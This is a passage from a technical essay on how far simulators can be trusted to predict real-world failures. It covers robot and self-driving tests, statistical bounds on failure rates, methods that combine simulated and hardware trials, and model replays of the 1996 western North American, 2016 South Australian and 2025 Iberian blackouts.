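The agent trained in simulation played far better than a human in simulation, but almost randomly on both physical set-ups. Timing cannot explain the failure on the first set-up, because the game still waited for each action. The camera image was slightly blurred, distorted and darker, which would hardly trouble a human player. The agents trained on the physical set-ups were also fragile, and both their scores fell to about 0.02 when the researchers shifted the cropped camera image by five pixels.

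The benchmark covers one game, with one trained agent per set-up, and has no safety constraint. The simulation training did not randomise the images, so the results show how bad transfer can be without precautions. Whether a similar collapse in performance would be dangerous depends on what the plant does when control is poor. For example, a robot dog that stands still earns no reward but keeps its joints away from their limits, whereas a voltage controller that stops responding could leave customers with excessive voltage all afternoon.

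The SPiDR trials measured both reward and cost. On the car, domain randomisation did worse than SPiDR on both measures because its faster policies often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward between simulation and hardware, but only domain randomisation exceeded the cost budget. A small loss of performance is therefore not evidence that a safety property has transferred.

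### False alarms and missed failures

When engineers pair each simulated run with a hardware run, they can find two kinds of simulator error. A false alarm is a predicted failure that does not happen on hardware, and a missed failure is an unsafe hardware run that the simulator predicted would be safe. False alarms waste engineers' time, but missed failures matter more for safety. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, calls the effect of missed failures "false confidence".

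In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a self-driving car in simulation and on hardware. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre.

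They simulated 1,294 versions of this encounter on a digital copy of a test track in California, and about 2% were unsafe. They then repeated seven of the versions on the real track with a pedestrian dummy, in 23 runs. Two of the seven had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe cases, and two had been comfortably safe.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested a small wheeled rover whose neural network steers it around a track using camera images. The researchers used an algorithm to search for small changes to the images that would make the rover leave the track. They tested 60 of these changes twice each in simulation and compared both results with what happened on the physical rover.

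| | Car on a test track | Rover with altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 23 | 120 |
| Predicted failures that did not occur | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 61 (5%) |
| Predicted safe runs that failed on hardware | 1 of 15 (7%) | 28 of 59 (47%) |
| Hardware failures that simulation missed | 1 of 6 (17%) | 28 of 86 (33%) |

For the rover, failure in simulation reliably predicted failure on hardware, but success in simulation predicted success on hardware little better than a coin toss. The car's results appear to show the reverse, but the sample is small. If the 15 runs predicted to be safe were independent, their true failure rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. The rover's figures are also less precise than 120 comparisons suggest, because each hardware result is counted twice, so the 28 missed failures could come from as few as 14 of the image changes.

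The rover's simulated track was a large oval, while its physical track had tighter turns and kept the rover closer to the edge. The researchers chose different tracks to see whether the image changes would work on more than one layout, so some missed failures may be due to the harder track rather than to errors in the simulated physics or camera. Testing the simulator itself would have required using the same track in both.

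The rates also depend heavily on which cases the researchers choose. Fremont and colleagues found that simulation missed one in six of the failures on the track, but they ran nearly twice as many predicted safe runs as predicted failures. In the full simulated set, predicted safe cases outnumbered predicted failures by about 49 to 1. If 7% of the roughly 1,268 predicted safe cases were actually dangerous, simulation would have missed about 85 dangerous cases and caught about 16 among the 26 it flagged, a miss rate of 84%. The true rate is probably lower, because ten of the 15 predicted safe runs used cases chosen for being close to failure.

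In simulation, the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but one of three track runs failed, with the car coming within 1.94 metres. The driving software had alternated between giving way and going first. In another test, the software failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. A small difference in timing or sensor data can change whether the car gives way, so a large safety margin in simulation does not guarantee one on the track.

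To measure the remaining gap, Fremont and colleagues recorded the pedestrian's actual timing in four track runs and used it to re-simulate each run five times. The largest mismatch between the car's real and simulated paths was equivalent to 5 to 11 metres or seconds, compared with 1 to 4 among repeated simulations of the same run. They concluded that the simulator was good enough to find useful tests but not to transfer a formal guarantee.

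### Where the wrong predictions come from

Some false alarms come from faults in the physics engine that researchers can find without any hardware. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examined simulated robots that place objects in thin-walled containers. In most of the failures, the engine calculated contact incorrectly. A fixed threshold in the collision detection made objects collide with surfaces they had not touched. With a smaller threshold, one policy's successes rose from 269 to 290 out of 300, and its runs with a contact error fell from 40 to 1. The study also found objects that passed through an open gripper, an error that could hide a collision and so cause a missed failure.

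Simulations may often miss failures because their sensors are idealised. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared pure simulation, a physical vehicle connected to a simulation, mixed reality and real driving. Only mixed reality, which keeps the complexity of real sensor data, reproduced the failures seen in real driving. This fits the Breakout result, where replacing a perfect image with a camera's view was enough to ruin the agent's play.

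Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) produces realistic images with a learned simulator, a video generation model used in place of a physics engine. The model takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and generates the images the cameras would record next. The policy then receives these images as input instead of real ones.

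The researchers compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 trials of eight versions of the policy on a two-armed robot. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. It also ranked the effects of unfamiliar conditions on the best version. New objects reduced success most, followed by new backgrounds and then distracting objects.

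To test safety, the team edited images of the robot's workspace to add hazards, then looked for dangerous behaviour in the generated video. They chose scenes where the robot had to understand both the image and the request, such as a user asking for "the bottle" when several are on the table and one is unsafe to handle. The team then recreated some of the scenes with real objects and saw the robot behave unsafely in the same way.

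These examples show that a video simulator can find real hazards before anyone stages them, but do not give an error rate. Calculating a false-alarm rate requires counting all the predicted behaviours the team tried to reproduce, including those that did not occur. Calculating a missed-failure rate requires robot trials in scenes where the simulator predicted safe behaviour. The accurate rankings cannot replace either measurement, because they concern how often the robot completes its task.

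### What a few trials can show

Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of runs. The probability of no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
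| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Small experiments can show that a controller transfers poorly from simulation to hardware, but they cannot establish that its failure rate is low. A controller that fails half the time has only a 0.1% chance of passing ten trials, so ten passes are strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But a controller that fails one time in 20 has a 60% chance of passing all ten.

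The number of trials to count also depends on the claim. Each of the five SPiDR policies completed its ten trials on the Go1 without falling. For a claim about one of these policies, $n$ is 10 and the bound is 26%. For a claim about the average failure rate of policies trained this way, all 50 trials count, but they are not fully independent because each group of ten shares a policy. For a claim about how often training produces a policy that would fall during such a test, $n$ is only 5 and the bound is 45%.

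Trials used to tune a controller, such as those that set the size of SPiDR's penalty, do not count as fresh evidence either. The final setting may have passed partly by luck, just as training selects policies that benefit from simulator errors. Engineers would need new trials with that setting to get a valid bound.

Showing that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Each run on Fremont and colleagues' track took 10 to 15 minutes, so 3,000 runs would take 500 to 750 hours, and a single failure would raise the required number to about 4,700. A limit on average cost is no easier to check when the cost comes from rare events. Controller B from the earlier voltage example, whose violations all fall on one day in 1,000, would show no violations in 99% of ten-day trials.

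### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

If a simulator predicts hardware results reasonably well, engineers can use it to get more information from each hardware trial. One method, control variates, corrects the hardware average for an unusually easy or difficult sample of scenarios. Suppose a robot has an average penalty of 6.0 in 20 real scenarios. In simulation, the same 20 scenarios have an average penalty of 5.0, while thousands of other scenarios average 5.5. The 20 scenarios were apparently 0.5 easier than usual, so a better estimate of the real average is 6.5.

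In general, let $\bar F_n$ be the average hardware result in $n$ paired scenarios, $\bar G_n$ the average simulated result in the same scenarios, and $\bar G_k$ the average in $k$ further scenarios that run only in simulation. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\bar F_n-\beta\,(\bar G_n-\bar G_k)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. In the example, $\beta$ is 1. A simulator that always underestimates cost by the same amount does no harm, because the error cancels in the difference between $\bar G_n$ and $\bar G_k$. The method needs the simulator to predict which scenarios are worse than others, not the exact cost of each.

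Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the variance of this estimate with the best choice of $\beta$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

Here $F$ is the hardware result of one scenario, and $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and hardware results. The simulator can explain a share $\rho^2$ of the variation between scenarios, and only hardware trials can average out the rest. With a correlation of 0.9 and unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate falls to $1-0.81$, or 19% of its original value, so 19 hardware trials give an estimate as precise as 100 would without simulation. With only four extra simulated scenarios per hardware trial, the variance falls to 35%. If the correlation is 0.5, unlimited simulation reduces it only to 75%.

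The paper tests the method on a self-driving car, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. Across 138 real drives through intersections, the simulated and real closest distances to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Adding 781 more simulated scenes reduced the variance of the estimated average by 83%. Without simulation, the same precision would have required 807 real drives.

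The results for a four-legged robot were much weaker. Luo and colleagues measured how accurately it followed speed commands in 200 paired trials and found a correlation of only 0.07 between the simulated and real errors. The simulator had been good enough to train a policy that worked on the robot, but its errors barely predicted which commands the robot would follow less accurately. The researchers then trained a model on 50 of the pairs to predict the real error from the command and the simulated error. The correlation rose to 0.62, but the variance of the estimate fell by only about 6%, partly because those 50 pairs could no longer contribute to the estimate. They say the improvement is equivalent to running 38% more hardware trials, but the variances they report imply about 6% more.

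Prediction-powered inference is a closely related method. In its basic form $\beta$ is 1, so the estimate is the simulated average plus the average difference between hardware and simulation in the paired trials, which is called the rectifier. This helps only if the differences vary less than the hardware results. If simulated and hardware results have equal variance, the correlation between them must exceed 0.5.

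In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to a robot arm that picks up objects, using a method called SureSim. They photographed about 120 real objects, turned each photograph into a 3D model, and scored how well the robot handled both versions. With 60 paired objects, 700 more in simulation, and a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated scores, the average width of the 90% confidence interval for the policy's score fell from 0.187 to 0.16. They estimate that SureSim needs over 25% fewer hardware trials than testing on hardware alone to reach the same precision.

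SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials if all the scenarios come from the same distribution. Control variate methods usually estimate the variance from the data, and this estimate can be too low when there are few pairs. When Badithela and colleagues tested control variates by treating one simulator as reality, the intervals contained the true average less often as the number of simulated samples grew. For a safety claim, a wider interval that is valid is better.

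The assumption about the distribution is also hard to satisfy. SureSim's extra simulated objects came from online collections, not from the set of real objects. If the extra objects were harder to pick up than the real ones, the estimate would be too low, and the rectifier could not correct this because it compares simulation with hardware only on the real objects. Luo and colleagues note a similar problem in driving data, which engineers often collect deliberately in interesting or dangerous situations.

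### Why the correlation may not hold for rare failures

A high correlation between simulated and real results mainly shows that the simulator predicts the most common runs well. Suppose a car makes 1,000 test drives. In 990 of them, the simulated and real distances to the nearest pedestrian are identical and spread evenly between 5 and 15 metres. In the other ten, the real camera fails to detect the pedestrian, and the car comes within 1 metre while the simulator predicts 6. The correlation is still about 0.99, although the simulator predicted none of the dangerous encounters.

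In SureSim's experiments, the correlation depended heavily on the choice of conditions. For one policy, it was 0.59 when the objects could start in any of four positions, one of which was difficult both in simulation and on hardware. Without that position, the correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation no longer improved the estimate. The simulation reproduced the difference between the hard position and the easy ones but could not predict which runs would fail in the easy positions. Similarly, a grid simulator could predict that voltage is lower on winter evenings without predicting which evening an inverter will disconnect.

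Engineers could instead calculate the correlation for failures, but this requires failures in the paired data. If the real system fails once in 1,000 runs, 138 paired runs have only a 13% chance of containing a failure. If they contain none, the estimated correlation comes entirely from runs without failures.

More simulation cannot solve this problem. Suppose a fraction $q$ of all runs are missed failures, in which the simulator predicts safety but the real system fails. The probability that $n$ paired runs contain no missed failures is $(1-q)^n$, however many more simulations engineers run. This is the formula for trials without a failure, so the same bounds apply. Suppose a simulator shows one failure in 100,000 runs, and 138 paired runs contain no failure in simulation or on hardware. Prediction-powered inference would estimate the real failure rate at one in 100,000, but the data are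 also consistent with a rate of about 2%. Showing that missed failures occur in fewer than one run in 1,000 still takes about 3,000 paired runs, unless engineers can justify further assumptions about the simulator.

Combined estimates are therefore most useful for averages and common violations. For rare failures, the choice of hardware trials matters more. Engineers can measure false alarms by repeating simulated failures on hardware, but to measure how often the simulator misses a failure, they must also repeat a random sample of the runs that passed in simulation. They can add trials in conditions where they suspect the simulator is inaccurate, such as poor light or a sudden voltage dip, as long as they do not treat these as a random sample.

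## Blackouts that grid models did not predict

No utility would black out a region to check its simulator. When a blackout happens anyway, it amounts to a paired experiment on a whole grid. Recorders store voltages, frequencies and power flows, and engineers can run the same event in the model that planners had trusted. Such a replay usually has three steps:

1. Engineers reconstruct the state of the grid just before the event from control-room measurements.
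2. They impose the recorded sequence of failures, such as the times at which lines and generators disconnected.
3. They simulate the grid's response and compare it with the recordings.

Because the failures in the second step are inputs to the model, a replay can show that the model responds wrongly to the loss of a generator, but not whether it would have predicted that loss.

### Western North America, 10 August 1996

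On 10 August 1996 the grid of western North America broke into four islands, losing 30,390 megawatts of load and affecting 7.49 million customers. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) replayed the minutes before the break-up in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*. All three worked at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that operates transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest.

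That afternoon, large amounts of power were flowing south from Canada and the Northwest to California over a group of alternating-current lines and a separate direct-current line. Two major lines in the Northwest were already out of service.

- **15:42.** A line carrying 1,300 megawatts sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power moved to other lines, and some of them reached 115% of their thermal rating.
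- **15:47.** A relay failure disconnected a second line, and a third sagged into a tree. Thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant then began to disconnect one after another, because their protection malfunctioned. Power and voltage started to oscillate across the grid.
- **The next minute.** Automatic generation control, a central system that adjusts power stations to restore frequency and planned exchanges, raised output mainly at plants farther up the Columbia River. This put more load on lines that were already stressed. As voltages fell, the direct-current line reached the limits of its controls and its power began to oscillate too.
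- **15:48:52.** The alternating-current lines to California disconnected, and the grid broke apart.

Planners across the region used a standard model that the Western Systems Coordinating Council (WSCC) had assembled from data that individual utilities supplied. When Kosterev and colleagues simulated the same sequence of failures with this model, the oscillations died out, voltages did not decline, the direct-current line carried steady power, and frequency dipped only 60% as far as it had in the recordings. A planner who had used the model to check that oscillations die out after these failures would have concluded that the grid was safe.

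### Five changes to the model

Kosterev and colleagues made five changes before the simulation resembled the recordings.

| Part of the model | Standard version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current line | Two terminals with simplified controls | Four terminals with detailed controls |
| Automatic generation control | Absent | Raises output at three hydroelectric plants |
| Large steam turbines | Raise output as soon as frequency falls | No immediate response |
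| Voltage control on the lower Columbia River | Slow controls and limits missing | Includes plant controllers, limiters and one operator's intervention |
| Loads in the Northwest and Canada | Draw constant current | A mixture of electric motors and other loads |

Changing the turbine model corrected the simulated frequency dip. The standard model had assumed that steam plants would respond immediately, but some run in a mode where the boiler takes minutes to respond. Adding the voltage controls made the simulated voltages on the lower Columbia agree with the recordings. After the first four changes, the simulated oscillations still had too much damping, so the researchers changed the simulated loads to remove the remaining difference.

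The damping ratio $\zeta$ describes how quickly an oscillation shrinks. From one cycle to the next, its size is multiplied by

$$e^{-2\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}$$

The oscillation dies out when the ratio is positive and grows when it is negative. The table compares the voltage recorded at Malin, a substation on the route to California, with the voltage simulated by the changed model.

| Stage | Recorded | Simulated |
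|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillations | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After automatic generation control acted | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

In the last stage, the real oscillation grew by 62% per cycle, doubling about every 6.7 seconds, while the simulated one grew by 49% per cycle, doubling about every 8.3 seconds. The changed model therefore reproduced the instability but slightly underestimated how fast it grew. This difference may not mean much, because the measured damping is uncertain. *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* (Hauer and Dagle, 1999) gives a damping of −6.3% for the end of the same oscillation, almost exactly the simulated value.

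Engineers had evidence against the standard model before the outage. According to Hauer and Dagle, a WSCC working group had found that oscillations between Canada and California sometimes had much less damping than the model predicted. The group had traced such errors to simplistic load models, incomplete models of important equipment and incorrect data. A report with these findings was circulating by May 1996, but planning practice had hardly changed by August.

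The grid's behaviour that day also showed warning signs. Damping of this oscillation fell from 8.4% in the morning to 3.7% after a line failed at 14:52, then to 3.5% after the failure at 15:42. Both later values were below the 4% that the WSCC region treated as dangerous. Hauer and Dagle estimate that better tools could have given operators about six minutes to act.

### Whether the corrected model was right

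A model adjusted until it matches one event may match it for the wrong reasons. Suppose the damping ratio is the amount generators add minus the amount loads subtract, and a recording shows −2%. A model in which generators add 6% and loads subtract 8% fits exactly, and so does one with 1% and 3%. On a cooler day, when the effect of loads is half as large, the first model gives +2%, which is stable, and the second gives −0.5%, which is unstable.

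Hauer and Dagle report that engineers at Powertech Labs, a Canadian company, also achieved a similar match for the 1996 outage with a different set of adjustments and without adding motors to the loads. BPA's engineers had concluded that changes in the direct-current line's control mode reduced stability, but Powertech's engineers found with their model that the line had little effect. They concluded that readjusting the stabilisers on a few generators would have prevented the oscillations. BPA's plans included better controls for the direct-current line and faster switching of capacitors.

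This dispute was hard to settle from the recordings. BPA's argument relied partly on small timing differences between oscillations at different places, but delays between recording channels could reach half a second. At 0.23 Hz, a half-second delay shifts the phase by 41 degrees, which Hauer and Dagle consider close to the differences that the analysis used.

Some of the five changes describe documented events, since engineers knew which plants were under automatic generation control that day and that an operator had intervened at another plant. The load change has less support, because Kosterev and colleagues chose the load mixture to improve the match, and it could have compensated for errors elsewhere. The replay is therefore very strong evidence that the standard model was wrong, but weaker evidence that every part of the new model was correct.

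The problem recurred on 4 August 2000, when Alberta's grid split off from its western neighbours during a violent oscillation. Planners had again relied on a simulation in which such an oscillation died out, according to *Model Validation Technical Workshop* (2013), a report by NASPI, an industry and government group that promotes synchronised grid measurements. NASPI does not say whether that simulation included the changes made after 1996, so we cannot conclude from this event that those changes failed.

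Hauer and Dagle recommend comparing a model with many disturbances, deliberate tests and the small fluctuations of normal operation, and rejecting physically unrealistic parameters even if they fit. An earlier calibration shows why a good fit is not enough. In 1977, BPA briefly connected a large resistor to the grid as a test, and engineers matched the response using physically impossible generator parameters. They later found realistic values that matched equally well.

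Engineers can also replay an event for a single power plant. They feed the voltage and frequency recorded where the plant connects to the grid into the plant's model, then compare the model's power output with the recorded output. Errors in the rest of the grid model cannot affect this comparison. NASPI reports that engineers can run this check up to ten times a year without taking the plant out of service, while North American standards then required a check every ten years. But accurate plant models do not guarantee an accurate grid model, because small errors can add up and interactions between plants also matter.

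### South Australia, 28 September 2016

In its final report on the South Australian blackout, published in March 2017, the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) described a simpler modelling error. Tornadoes damaged three transmission lines, and the resulting short circuits caused six voltage dips in about two minutes. Wind turbines can normally stay connected through such a dip, but the turbines' protection at eight wind farms allowed only a preset number of dips within two minutes.

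When the count reached its limit, the turbines cut their output. Nine wind farms together lost 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. More power then flowed in from the neighbouring state of Victoria to replace it, until protection disconnected the overloaded link. The remaining generation could not supply the state, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

AEMO had not known about the limit, and the wind farms' models did not include it, so simulations with those models could not have revealed it. Even if engineers had run the exact sequence of six dips, the simulated turbines would have stayed connected. Hardware-in-the-loop tests with a real turbine would also have missed the limit if each included only one dip.

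AEMO's later modelling indicated that South Australia would have remained connected to Victoria if the wind farms had not reduced their output. The wind farms' owners soon changed the turbine settings to tolerate more voltage dips. Engineers could read the limit in the turbines' settings, so this correction did not depend on how well a curve fitted, as the load mixture in the 1996 replay did.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

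The power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, organised the official investigation. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's first caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Devices that absorb reactive power lower the voltage, while lightly loaded transmission lines produce it and raise the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes two periods of oscillation that began at 12:03 and 12:19. To damp them, operators reconnected about ten lines, reduced exports to France and disconnected some of the reactors that absorb reactive power. The oscillations died out, but these measures contributed to a second problem by raising the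 voltage.

Solar and wind plants in the south-west then began to disconnect because their protection detected excessive voltage:

| Time | Generation lost | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | 1,082 MW |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW | 2,010 MW |

Each loss raised the voltage further. Renewable plants in Spain operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, the strongest absorption in their normal range, plants producing 2,010 megawatts absorb about 400 megavars. That absorption stops when the plants disconnect. The lines then also carry less power, so they produce more reactive power than they consume.

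### What the day-ahead study assumed

Every day, Red Eléctrica, Spain's transmission operator, calculates which power stations must run the next day to keep the grid secure, even if the market has not selected them. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) states that these calculations always assume that all plants meet their legal obligations. For the Iberian blackout, the operator blames one group of plants that disconnected incorrectly and another that failed to control voltage as the rules required. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports that a Spanish government committee put much of the blame on the operator for failing to calculate the right mix of generation, which the operator disputed.

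The plants' owners emphasise the operator's choices. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of Spain's largest electricity companies, paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit, for its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). The review reports that one of the two generators assigned to control voltage in the south-west became unavailable the night before the blackout, and the operator, Red Eléctrica, did not schedule a replacement. The number of large generators controlling voltage was then the lowest of the year. Bialek adds that Red Eléctrica did tell another plant to start on the day of the blackout, but the plant could not connect in time.

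ENTSO-E's panel found evidence for both sides' complaints. Some conventional generators did not absorb reactive power as required, and many protection settings differed from the rules or from what the grid needed. The panel also identified renewable plants' fixed power factor and the manual switching of reactors as causes. Its 49 members included one from Red Eléctrica and three from Spain's regulator, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, but experts from the Austrian and Hungarian operators led it. The panel did not assign legal responsibility. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the power companies, and it had announced no results when Bialek's paper appeared in August.

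For a safety study, whether the assumption was strong enough matters more than who broke it. EPRI explains that a generator complied with the Spanish rule if it met its voltage-control requirement in 75% of the five-minute samples in each hour, so it could miss three of the 12 samples and still comply. The cascade took less than 90 seconds, so every generator could have obeyed the rule for the hour and still have absorbed too little reactive power when the grid needed it. A more cautious study would have checked whether voltage stayed within limits if several generators absorbed only part of the required amount.

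The limit on transmission voltage had a similar weakness. Bialek notes that voltages on Spain's 400-kilovolt network stayed below the permitted maximum of 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18, but plants were already disconnecting by then. Investigators found that protection at some plants was set to act at voltages below the required limits. Many plants also connect through a transformer to a local 220-kilovolt network, where voltage can become excessive while the 400-kilovolt side is still within its limits. The transformer can correct this by changing its tap position, but EPRI gives a typical delay of 10 to 60 seconds before the first change, while voltage in some places rose by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds.

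A study that checked only settled voltages on the main network could miss this sequence completely. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) points out that studies of cascading failures usually model failures that spread through overloaded lines, as Grid2Op does, but this cascade spread because each disconnection raised the voltage at neighbouring plants' relays.

### Replaying the Iberian blackout

Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, presents simulations by three professors at Comillas university in Madrid. They reconstructed the grid's state at 12:30 and disconnected renewable plants in the south-west of the model until voltage became uncontrollable. At Carmona, a substation near Seville, this happened after a loss of 1,268 megawatts. Rouco puts the real losses at 1,085 megawatts after the second disconnection and 1,635 after the third, a smaller total than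 the panel's. With either set of figures, the model reaches its limit between the second and third disconnections, which agrees well with the real collapse.

The team then changed the conditions to see what would have helped:

| Simulated case | Loss that Carmona could withstand |
|---|---|
| Grid as it was at 12:30 | 1,268 MW |
| With the power stations that ran on 30 April | 2,758 MW |
| Without the operator's line and reactor switching from 12:00 to 12:30 | 2,964 MW |

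Rouco concludes that the blackout happened because too few conventional generators were controlling voltage in the south and centre. The simulations support the narrower claim that more of these generators would have left a larger margin. Endesa and Iberdrola commissioned this work too, and both alternative cases in the presentation change decisions that Red Eléctrica made. The presentation has no case in which the existing generators absorb all the reactive power required of them, or in which every plant's protection meets the rules. Running those cases in the same model would show how much each party's conduct contributed to the blackout.

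These simulations also take the disconnections as inputs. Predicting them would require the protection settings and the voltages inside each plant's local network, and some of this information is missing. EPRI notes that many devices that disconnected early had no high-resolution recordings. According to Bialek, the panel could not establish the cause of most disconnections in the third group. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that there were too few synchronised recorders to reconstruct the earlier oscillations fully.

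Replays have still helped to test popular explanations. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronisation with the rest of Europe even with much higher inertia, the tendency of heavy rotating generators to resist changes in frequency. Similarly, Bialek reports that the automatic disconnection of customers raised the voltage further, but that blocking it would not have prevented the collapse.

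Testing the day-ahead study directly would require its inputs. EPRI reviewed the Spanish government's report, Red Eléctrica's report and ENTSO-E's factual report of October 2025, and notes that they do not specify which network layout and generation the operator had studied. Operators reconnected lines during the morning. If the study assumed that those lines would stay disconnected, its model could have been accurate for that layout, which was no longer in use by 12:30. If the study included the lines and still predicted acceptable voltages, the error would be in the model or in its assumptions about the plants.

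### Comparing the omissions

The three blackouts involved different combinations of missing elements, wrong settings or behaviour, and untested conditions.

| Blackout | Missing element | Wrong setting or behaviour | Untested condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western North America, 1996 | Automatic generation control and detailed controls of the direct-current line | Response of steam turbines and loads | Heavy imports from Canada after several line failures |
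| South Australia, 2016 | Limit on the number of voltage dips | None needed to explain the event | Six dips in two minutes |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Relays inside plants' local networks, which cascade studies usually omit | Protection set too low, and generators absorbing too little reactive power | Few generators controlling voltage, with many lines reconnected |

The entries for 2025 are less certain than the others because the contents of the day-ahead study are not public. For example, Red Eléctrica may have modelled some local relays with the settings the rules required.

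Running more simulations helps only with untested conditions, and only if the model includes the equipment that matters in those conditions. Engineers can find a wrong setting by comparing the model with the installed device, but an element missing from the model is harder to find because nobody knows to look for it until the equipment behaves unexpectedly.

Two other blackouts that EPRI describes also involved inverter-based resources. In Brazil in 2023, inaccurate models of these plants left the grid operator unaware of the risk. The failure of one 500-kilovolt line then started a cascade that cut power to about 30 million people. In Sri Lanka in February 2025, a long-lasting fault lowered the voltage, and protection functions disconnected rooftop solar inverters across the country. Investigators had to go door to door to collect records from thousands of inverters.

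### The bias of studying only failures

Blackouts give a biased sample of a grid model's predictions. Suppose a grid experiences 1,000 serious disturbances. The model wrongly predicts stability in five of them, which become blackouts, and correctly predicts the outcome of the other 995. Someone who studied only the blackouts would find that the model failed every time, although its overall error rate was 0.5%. Investigators also look for errors until they can explain a blackout, and they would probably find some in the model even on an ordinary day.

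The bias can also make a model look better than it is. The model might predict far too much damping in 200 of the other disturbances without anyone noticing, because the real grid had enough damping to remain stable. The five blackouts would then be only a small share of the cases the model got wrong.

Studying blackouts also does not reveal a model's false alarms. From about 1985, the western North American model predicted severe oscillations at 0.7 Hz between northern California and Arizona, so utilities restricted power transfers and planned new damping controls. Hauer and Dagle report that real damping at this frequency was usually better than predicted, while the model underestimated the danger of the slower oscillation that broke up the grid in 1996. An investigation of that outage alone would find that the model underestimated the slower oscillation, but not that its 0.7 Hz predictions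 had led to years of unnecessary restrictions.

To estimate how often a model is wrong, engineers would have to replay disturbances in simulation whether or not they led to a blackout. Smaller events, such as the repeated disconnections of solar and wind plants in North America, provide some of this evidence. But replaying ordinary disturbances can miss errors, because they may never activate the protection that causes a blackout. South Australia's turbines could ride through a single voltage dip, so a replay of one would have matched the recordings without revealing the limit on repeated dips.

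## Surveys comparing grid models with installed equipment

Engineers can check for wrong settings before a blackout by comparing a plant's model with its installed equipment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's transmission grids, began such a survey in 2024. It had analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which solar, wind and battery plants unexpectedly cut their output. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies* (2024) reports a total loss of nearly 15,000 megawatts, about 10,000 of it between 2020 and 2024.

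*Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (NERC, 2025) reports that planning studies had not predicted these events and that NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards. The total is the sum of separate events, which averaged about 1,500 megawatts each. Part of the rise after 2020 may reflect the larger number of plants. Like blackouts, these events are a biased sample because they leave out plants that have never failed, which a survey can include.

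### How settings decide what a plant does

Castellanos points out in *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus* that solar plants can disconnect because of their configuration and not only because of physical stress. Suppose a short circuit lowers the voltage at a plant to 60% of normal. Because this is below a threshold, perhaps 90%, the inverters' software switches to a ride-through mode with different rules for how much current to inject. When a relay disconnects the faulty line, the voltage jumps back up, and if the voltage exceeds a second threshold, the software disconnects the inverters. Raising that second threshold from 110% to 120% could keep the same hardware connected through the same event.

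A planner usually learns these settings from a file. The plant's owner, often with help from the manufacturer or a consultant, enters the settings as model parameters and sends the file to the local transmission planner. Other engineers combine the files from all the plants into a model of the whole interconnection, the area whose generators run in step with one another.

Some owners send a standard library model, which has generic equations and adjustable parameters, while others send an equipment-specific model written by the manufacturer. NERC considers library models good enough for the interconnection-wide model but recommends equipment-specific ones for detailed local studies. It also warns that a library model's default parameters are only there to help a simulation start and do not describe any particular plant. Only 7% of owners submit both kinds, according to RTO Insider's *NERC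 Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date*.

### Phasor and electromagnetic-transient models

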